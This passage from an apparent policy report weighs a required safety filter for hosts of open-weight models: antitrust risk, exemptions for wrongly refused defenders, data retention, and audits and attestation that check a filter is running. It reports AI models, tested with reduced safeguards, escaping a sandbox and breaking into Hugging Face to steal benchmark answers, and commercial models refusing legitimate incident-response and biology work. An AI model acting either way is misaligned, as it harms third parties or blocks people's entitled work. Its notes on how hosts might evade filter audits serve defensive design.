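The "moat" objection could apply to a hosting condition too. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google wrote a standard that required a large guard model and a team on call day and night, they could meet it easily while many small hosts could not. To reduce this risk, the agreement should set the result a filter must achieve and leave each host free to choose its classifier and prices. Any host should be able to join the agreement on the same terms, and an independent body that includes small hosts and customers should write the standard.

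Rules about outsiders need particular care because an agreement among members to refuse to deal with unfiltered hosts, or to press marketplaces to remove them, could look like a boycott of competitors. A marketplace that decides on its own to label filtered hosts faces less legal risk.

Hosts can also avoid much of the problem by not making an agreement with each other. Moonshot could put the same filter clause in its separate contract with each large host, or a large buyer could require filters in its own purchasing rules. Either approach could still be unlawful, particularly if the hosts use the developer or the buyer to coordinate. But both would be easier to defend than an agreement between direct competitors, and would change the hosts' payoffs in much the same way.

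## Legitimate users refused, and what exceptions would need

A wrong refusal loses the host some business, but it can harm the customer far more during an emergency. In July 2026 commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's security team read the logs of an attack on the company's own systems. Case reports like this show what can happen but not how often, because people publicise the refusals that hurt them, not the requests that went through. The best-documented cases also involve closed models, so they are only indirect evidence about filters on hosted open-weight ones.

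### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers that normally block such work in order to see their full ability. The models had no direct internet access, but they got it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software for installing packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke into its production database to get them. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved.

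The attack ran from 9 to 13 July. After stopping it, Hugging Face's team had a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team wanted AI agents to analyse the whole log, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The model providers' safeguards blocked those requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

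*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". At the time, Anthropic was passing blocked Fable requests to an Opus model, but Opus also refused requests from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model had carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials found in its own investigation, realised that both companies were looking at the same incident, and announced this the next day. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders fewer refusals, but Hugging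 Face had already analysed its logs with GLM-5.2.

### If every host of GLM-5.2 had filtered

A hosting condition would not have stopped Hugging Face's security team, because it covers companies that sell access to a model and the team was running GLM-5.2 for itself. But Hugging Face is also a host, so a clause that bound "any company that hosts models" could have unintentionally restricted the team. The agreement should state that it does not cover internal use.

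A smaller company without suitable hardware might not have had that option. After a refusal from Anthropic, its obvious next step would have been a serverless endpoint for GLM-5.2. If every host filtered for cyberattacks, the same logs would probably have triggered a similar refusal there. The company could still have rented GPUs and installed the model, but that would be hard for a small team during a break-in. One reader asked under Hugging Face's post whether firms with few GPUs could copy its approach, and another replied that four of NVIDIA's small Spark computers would be enough.

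Misusers can get around a hosting condition by running models elsewhere, and so can defenders whom a filter has wrongly blocked. If an agreement removed those alternatives, its exemptions would become much more important.

### Two readings of the case

Some people conclude that filters should not bind open-weight models. OpenAI's models attacked with reduced safeguards, while the defenders had to use models with safeguards switched on. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that vendors' safeguards constrain people who follow the rules and hardly anyone else. It says vendors regularly refuse to help with security testing, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. It describes local open-weight models as the only reliable way to do that work at present.

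OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, draws a different conclusion in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. It argues that the provider had no basis for treating this request differently from an attacker's, because it could not check who was asking or where the logs came from. OpenMined proposes that a security team send verifiable claims about its identity, the origin of its logs and its purpose, and that the provider grant a narrow exception on that basis. OpenMined is developing technology of this kind, so it has an interest in the proposal. Proof of where the logs came from would not be enough on its own, because an intruder may be able to copy logs from the network they have broken into.

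The case is better evidence for an exemption than for having no filters. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and a hosting condition would not restrict the fallback it used. The attack came from a developer testing its own models, which no rule for hosts would have prevented, so it is poor evidence about whether filters stop people who rely on a host. But Mishcon de Reya's objection still applies to small defenders, because an exemption does not help them if they cannot get it in time.

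### Refusals in biology, medicine and ordinary security work

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this affected people who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. An update in August cut the number of queries redirected this way by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of filtering such requests with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

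OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Neither company reports what share of legitimate biologists it turns away. The 85% measures an improvement from a very strict starting point, so a host can't use it to predict its own refusals.

A customer who uses a model through another company can also be unable to get an exemption from either company. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, developers of security software reported that Anthropic's safeguards blocked most of their prompts to Opus 4.8. They applied to Anthropic for an exemption and were told to apply through Cursor, where they found no way to do so. According to a reply in the thread, Cursor was working on a way to apply and would offer it to enterprise teams first. A marketplace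 with dozens of hosts could easily have the same problem.

Comparable cases from content moderation and fiction are harder to find. Moderators have to submit abusive text to classify it, and novelists write about murder, so a filter with broad categories could refuse both.

### Four remedies

The remedies differ most in what the host has to know about the customer.

| Remedy | What the host must know | Does it work without stored prompts? | Would it have helped Hugging Face? |
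|---|---|---|---|
| Verified-user programme | Who the customer is and what work they do | Yes for the vetting; later supervision is harder | Only with approval before the attack |
| Filter limited to a few severe harms | Nothing | Yes | Probably not, if the list included cyberattacks |
| Visible refusal with a reason | Nothing | Yes | It would have saved some time |
| Appeal | The disputed text, which the customer can supply | Yes, if the customer keeps a copy | Only with a decision within hours |

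Anthropic accepts one application per organisation to its Cyber Verification Program and aims to respond within seven business days. At that speed, a team that applied on Monday 13 July would have heard back by 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Incident responders therefore need approval in advance or a separate emergency route.

Approved users still face some filtering. In a copy of an approval letter posted by Fintable (2026), Anthropic ties the exemption to a particular organisation's account and continues to block ransomware development and mass data theft. It also warns that approved users may still be wrongly refused. A host could do the same, because defenders who need to analyse ransomware seldom need a model to write it.

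OpenAI now calls its exemptions for security work Daybreak. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and their planned work. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers incident response and malware analysis, but on the newest models OpenAI reduces refusals only for organisations approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Those organisations must still switch the exemption on for each request, which is a sensible precaution because employees' everyday requests keep the normal filter.

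These programmes would need changes before hosts of open-weight models could use them. OpenAI forbids approved customers from passing the exemption on to their own customers, but many of a host's customers build products for other people. For example, a security firm that serves small businesses would need an exemption covering that work. OpenAI says its contract terms also remove the usual limits on the customer's liability, which could put off a small firm with good reasons to apply.

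Biology programmes are narrower still. OpenAI accepts selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic developed its life-science programme with the US government. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic initially offered the less restricted model only to a set of American organisations. A legitimate university laboratory outside the US could therefore fail to qualify.

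No single developer can vet everyone who uses an open-weight model, so hosts would have to do it. Dozens of hosts could each examine the same hospital or security firm, or one shared body could issue an approval that every host accepts. A shared approval would also suit marketplaces, because it could be sent with the request. It would need to expire and be easy to cancel, since criminals would have a good reason to steal it.

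**Narrower filters.** The best remedy for moderators, novelists and patients is a filter that blocks only a short list of severe harms, because they then don't have to prove anything. Careful definitions also help. Anthropic achieved its 85% reduction by rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, describing harmless uses in detail, and retraining the classifier. In September it also began letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them, and reported that its security filter intervened about 60% less often per coding session.

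Hosts could also apply different rules to requests and answers. Hugging Face's team gave the model exploit code and wanted a timeline back, whereas someone building an attack usually wants the model to write the code. An exchange classifier like Anthropic's might allow the first use and block the second, but it would still have trouble with an intruder who submits a failed attack and asks what went wrong.

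A security analyst who sees that a request was refused knows to try another tool. If the host weakened the answer without notice, the analyst might rely on a timeline with events missing. Anthropic notifies users when its security and biology filters intervene. But in June 2026 it announced other safeguards for Fable 5 that would make the model less effective without telling the user, apparently aimed at people developing competing models. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions.

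A hosting condition should prohibit refusals without notice. The notice should name the category of harm and link to the appeal form. It need not reveal the filter's score or the words that triggered the refusal, since those details would mainly help people trying to get past the filter.

**Appeals.** OpenAI asks a customer who disputes a refusal for the exact message, the time, the request's identification number and a short description with sensitive details removed. A host that doesn't store prompts can use a similar process if the customer resends the text, which the host can run through the same version of the classifier to check whether it is blocked. Someone still has to judge whether the work is legitimate, and an incident responder may be unwilling to show a stranger logs that contain passwords.

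### Customers who pay for no logs

A host can verify a customer's identity without storing what they write. A no-logging policy becomes a problem later, when the host wants to check that an exempt customer is doing the work they described.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero data retention from the security exemption. The programme still required retention in July. Anthropic says it now makes an exception for organisations that it has separately excused from retention on its most capable models. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, zero retention is turned off for requests that use the exemption through Cursor. An exemption that required retention would have left the attacker's data and Hugging Face's own compromised credentials with another company.

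From June 2026, Anthropic stores prompts and answers on its most capable models for 30 days, including for most customers who previously had zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, like the ransomware project split into innocent-looking requests, shows up only across many requests. This is a serious reason to keep data, but many regulated businesses found the 30-day storage hard to accept.

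Both large developers have since designed a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns across the records and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue employee, but it would do little against a customer who is the attacker, since that customer would review the warnings about itself.

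OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version that deals with this better. OpenAI's staff never see the text, but they receive the category and severity of a warning and can act on the account. The customer can then share the text if they want to appeal.

Few small hosts could build either system, but they could keep a much simpler record of only the time and category of each account's flags. If an exempt hospital account suddenly triggered fifty malware warnings in one night, the host could notice and ask the hospital about it before suspending access. The host would still miss a divided project. For the most dangerous exemptions, such as professional virology, a host could reasonably require the customer to keep its own full records and produce them if asked. Customers who refuse could still use the service with its normal filter.

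## Checking that a host really runs the filter

A host that weakens its filter saves money and refuses fewer customers, and most customers would notice only slightly faster service. A hosting condition therefore needs an outside check. Audits of which model a host is running show that live services often differ from what customers expect, and the same methods are a useful starting point for checking filters.

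### Four audits of live services

Auditors compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, which they run themselves or access through the developer. A model's answers can vary between runs, so the auditors look for a difference larger than the trusted copy's variation.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 100 ordinary prompts to each service and collected one answer to each prompt. They also generated 100 answers to every prompt with their own copy of the model. They scored each answer by how highly the copy ranked its tokens, then found where the host's answer ranked among the copy's 100 answers. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so clustered positions indicate a difference.

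In repeated trials, this test flagged a small Llama model at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, at least 96% of the time. It did not reliably flag a Mistral model at Hugging Face or a Gemma model at Nebius. The test is weak at detecting 8-bit compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, so a host could pass it without serving the full model.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study of five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. They ran the answers through a trusted copy of the model and measured how strongly it favoured tokens other than the ones in the answers. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's matched the compressed version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra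 diverged more.

Some companies resell access to models that others run. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, audited eleven of these platforms with questions about obscure numerical facts. They chose questions to which the genuine model consistently gives the same answer, even if it is wrong, because other models are less likely to repeat it. They flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, 10 of which claimed to offer Claude models. One platform's "Claude Opus 4.6" answered 48% of the questions differently from the genuine model, whose own answers varied on only 4%. The method raised no false alarms in 16 control tests on genuine endpoints.

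Seven of the platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a high price. Fang and colleagues flagged the cheap version on five platforms and the expensive one on only one. That pattern looks like substitution, but they did not determine the cause. Claude is a closed model, so most of these results are only indirect evidence about hosts of open-weight models. Of the open-weight models in the audit, they flagged GLM-4.7 on two of five platforms and DeepSeek-V3.2 on none.

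Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared six third-party services for a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own. They sent each service 600 one-token requests, using 12 fixed prompts, and checked whether the frequency of each answer matched the probabilities from DeepSeek. All six third-party services differed significantly, while DeepSeek's own service passed the test. Wu and colleagues work at Tencent, which competes with several of these hosts in cloud computing, but they have published their code so others can repeat the test.

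### Innocent differences, and what the audits miss

Some of these differences have innocent causes. Karvonen and colleagues found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, the fixed text that software places around a customer's message. They thought this probably explained much of the divergence. Zhu and colleagues tried another test, which flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service every time because its answers lacked a leading space. When they restored the space, the difference was no longer significant.

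The audits are therefore better evidence that services vary without anyone noticing than that hosts cheat. Unnoticed variation is still a problem for a hosting condition, because a filter can also fail by accident. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded the model's answers for weeks before anyone detected it. An outside check would help honest hosts find faults like this.

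None of the four audits tests whether a filter is running. They mostly use harmless questions, which a good filter lets through, so a host could pass all four without a filter. A host with a good filter could also fail because of its chat template.

### Designing a filter audit

To audit a filter, a tester must send harmful requests that a working filter should block. If a request fails, the tester has to work out whether the filter blocked it or the model refused it.

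Open weights make it easier to check for a filter because the tester can run the same model without one and keep only the requests that it answers every time. If the host refuses one of those requests, its filter is the likely cause. An unusual chat template could also make the host's model refuse more often, so the agreement should require a specific error code for filter blocks as a second source of evidence. On a dedicated endpoint, the tester could upload a model modified not to refuse requests, so the filter would be the main explanation for any refusal.

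Keeping only the requests that a model answers makes the test harder than usual, because many will look more innocent than the average harmful one. The tester should therefore set the pass mark by running a known filter on the same requests, not by copying a recall figure from a public benchmark.

To test the output filter separately, the tester needs requests that pass the input filter but lead the trusted copy to write a harmful answer. Otherwise, a host could switch off its output filter and still pass the test.

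The test requests also have to be secret and change often. Wu and colleagues point out that a host can recognise a published set of questions and send only those to the genuine model. A host could likewise switch the filter on only for known test requests.

A filter audit has an advantage over a model audit here, because a host that can recognise new harmful requests well enough to filter only those has in effect built a filter. To cheat without building one, the host would have to recognise the tester's accounts or wording. Testers could make this much harder by using new wording and ordinary-looking accounts.

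An account that sends only harmful requests looks unusual, so test accounts would need to send ordinary ones too. If one request in 20 is harmful and the rest are everyday coding and writing, a test with 100 harmful requests needs 2,000 requests in all. At the prices used earlier, these would cost about $5 for the mid-priced model or $27 for Kimi K3. Writing the test requests and managing the accounts would probably cost far more.

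A host that suspends accounts after repeated flags would also interrupt the audit. If it allows ten flags and blocks 70% of harmful requests, each account lasts for about 14 harmful requests, so the tester needs about seven accounts. If the host checks its customers' identities, the tester may have to buy access through cooperating businesses. Members' permission for good-faith testing should cover these audits, but members should not know in advance when the tests will happen or which accounts the tester will use.

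### How many harmful requests are enough

Suppose a host has promised 70% recall, and the tester wants to catch it if the true figure has fallen to 50%. With 100 harmful requests, an honest host will block about 70 and the weakened filter about 50. Chance will move these counts by a typical amount, the standard deviation:

standard deviation = √(number of requests × recall × (1 − recall))

The standard deviation is 4.6 for the honest host and 5 for the host with the weakened filter. A pass mark of 61 is about two standard deviations from both expected results, so the honest host would fail about 2% of the time and the host with the weakened filter would pass about 2% of the time. Detecting a smaller difference with the same confidence takes many more requests.

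| Promised recall | Weakened recall | Harmful requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | About 100 |
| 70% | 60% | About 380 |
| 70% | 65% | About 1,500 |

An audit like this can catch a filter that a host has switched off or seriously weakened, but enforcing a precise recall figure would take many more requests. The request counts in the table apply to each harm in each language, so testing three harms in four languages would take about 1,200 requests even for the largest difference listed.

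The tester should spread the requests over different days and hours. A host could keep a good filter but skip it when its servers are busy. If a filter with 70% recall runs on only 71% of requests, the overall recall falls to about 50%. Testing only at quiet times would miss this.

A second test with new requests should come before any penalty. If the two results are independent, an honest host would fail both about once in 2,500 audits.

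### Using a filter's false alarms as a fingerprint

The live test could be much smaller if each host gave the tester a confidential copy of its filter. The tester could then measure recall on thousands of requests offline and use the live service only to confirm that the same filter was running there.

A tester could adapt Fang and colleagues' use of repeatable wrong answers to check whether a host runs the filter. The tester could use the deposited copy of the filter to find harmless requests that it always blocks, but that the main model would answer and other common classifiers let through. If the live service also blocks those requests, it is probably running the deposited filter.

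A few dozen such requests would reveal quite small lapses. If the host skips its filter on one request in ten, the chance that at least one of 29 gets through is 95%:

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

The test sends nothing dangerous and should rarely lead to an accidental release of harmful information. It also lets each host choose its own classifier. But the host would have to deposit every update promptly, or a legitimate improvement to the filter could look like cheating. Nobody appears to have tried this method on a live filter, so a tester should first run it on hosts willing to switch their filters on and off as a control.

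### Attestation

Test requests can only sample what a host does, but attestation could give more direct evidence about the software that handles a particular request. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operating system and administrators cannot read or change.

When software loads into this protected area, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code, which changes if anyone alters it. The hardware then signs a certificate containing the fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the chip manufacturer or cloud provider. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. If they match, the program encrypts the prompt and sends it.

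If the approved version includes a filter, the certificate is evidence that the machine started software containing that filter. The filter can read the prompt inside the protected area and block it without the host's staff seeing the text. This would suit a host like Hetzner, which promises not to store customers' data.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for AI agents, built on Amazon's protected servers. The developer can keep the agent's design private, while a public program around the agent sends text to Llama Guard 3. Each answer comes with a certificate that covers this program, the request and the answer. In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues changed the program's code, the certificate or the answer, and the check detected every change.

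The protection made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and producing a certificate took another tenth of a second. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary small one. That increase is large for a hobbyist's agent but small for a host that spends several dollars an hour on GPUs. Running a large model inside protected hardware could have other drawbacks that this experiment did not measure.

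Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts in the experiment. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent can be unsafe even when a certificate shows that a filter ran. Llama Guard also ran outside the protected server, through OpenRouter, so the certificate covered the program that called the classifier but not the classifier itself. A hosting condition should require the classifier to run inside the protected server too, because otherwise the host could change the classifier without changing the certificate.

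Attestation also doesn't show whether a host uses the approved software for everyone. A host could run one server with the filter for customers who ask for certificates and another without it for those who don't, and a person seeking ransomware would use the second. The tester would therefore still need ordinary accounts to look for servers that don't provide certificates, and marketplaces could help by refusing to send requests to them.

 

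According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of a certificate depends on the design of the protected hardware, how current the list of approved software is, and the manufacturer's signing system. The list matters a good deal for filters because every update produces a new fingerprint. If hosts must install updates within days, the tester has to approve them just as quickly. Ansari also lists subversion of attestation by the host as a threat to plan for.

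### Private inference in late 2026

Private inference means running a model in protected hardware so that the provider cannot read customers' prompts. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI began testing such a service with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the service is still in alpha and has no published price. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI conference talk, Tetali argues that the same technology can support both privacy and protection against misuse.

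Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell private inference, including for open-weight models. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes serious weaknesses at all three. The last column of the table shows how these weaknesses would affect a filter.

| Provider | What went wrong | What it could mean for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | Attackers broke in through a monitoring dashboard and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection | The host could advertise a protected filter while requests go through unprotected software |
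| NEAR AI | An administrative route had no password, and a second flaw let an attacker reach it and run malicious code | An intruder could disable the filter after the hardware had recorded its fingerprint |
| Venice | The key for encrypting answers travelled outside the encryption, where Venice's server could replace it | The filter might still work, but an insider could read the answers |

The Phala case came to light after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which had supplied most of Phala's traffic, at 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, then stopped sending it requests. This suggests that marketplaces could heavily penalize hosts, at least smaller ones, that fail a filter audit.

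This software has had little outside review. Miller knows of only one professional audit, a 2025 review of a component that these providers share. Volunteers do much of the other reviewing. One company, teemoon, reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software versions and noticed the missing password in August, but not the two flaws that made the November attack possible. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, failed to find the problem at Venice.

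For now, a hosting condition would work better if it allowed attestation as extra evidence but did not require it. A host with attestation certificates could qualify for fewer live tests but would still need to undergo some.

### Misuse spread across many accounts

A filter that runs correctly on every request can still miss the ransomware project when it is split into innocent-looking parts, and a private filter that keeps no record of past requests cannot connect them. The protected software could keep an encrypted history for each account and check new requests against it, but that would help only if the whole project stayed on one account. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that require checks on more than one request. Its August announcement does not explain how its system would link accounts whose owners hold separate encryption keys.

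A host can still see who pays for each account and when they use it, even if it cannot read the prompts. It could use this to find accounts that belong to the same person. But if the person spreads the project across several hosts, no single host has enough information. Sharing records of flagged requests would not help much, because the separate parts may never trigger a flag.

Protected software could find such a project only by comparing the contents of prompts from many customers and hosts. It would have to store text that many customers pay hosts not to keep. That stored text would be a very attractive target, and the NEAR AI attack shows that intruders can get inside the protected area.
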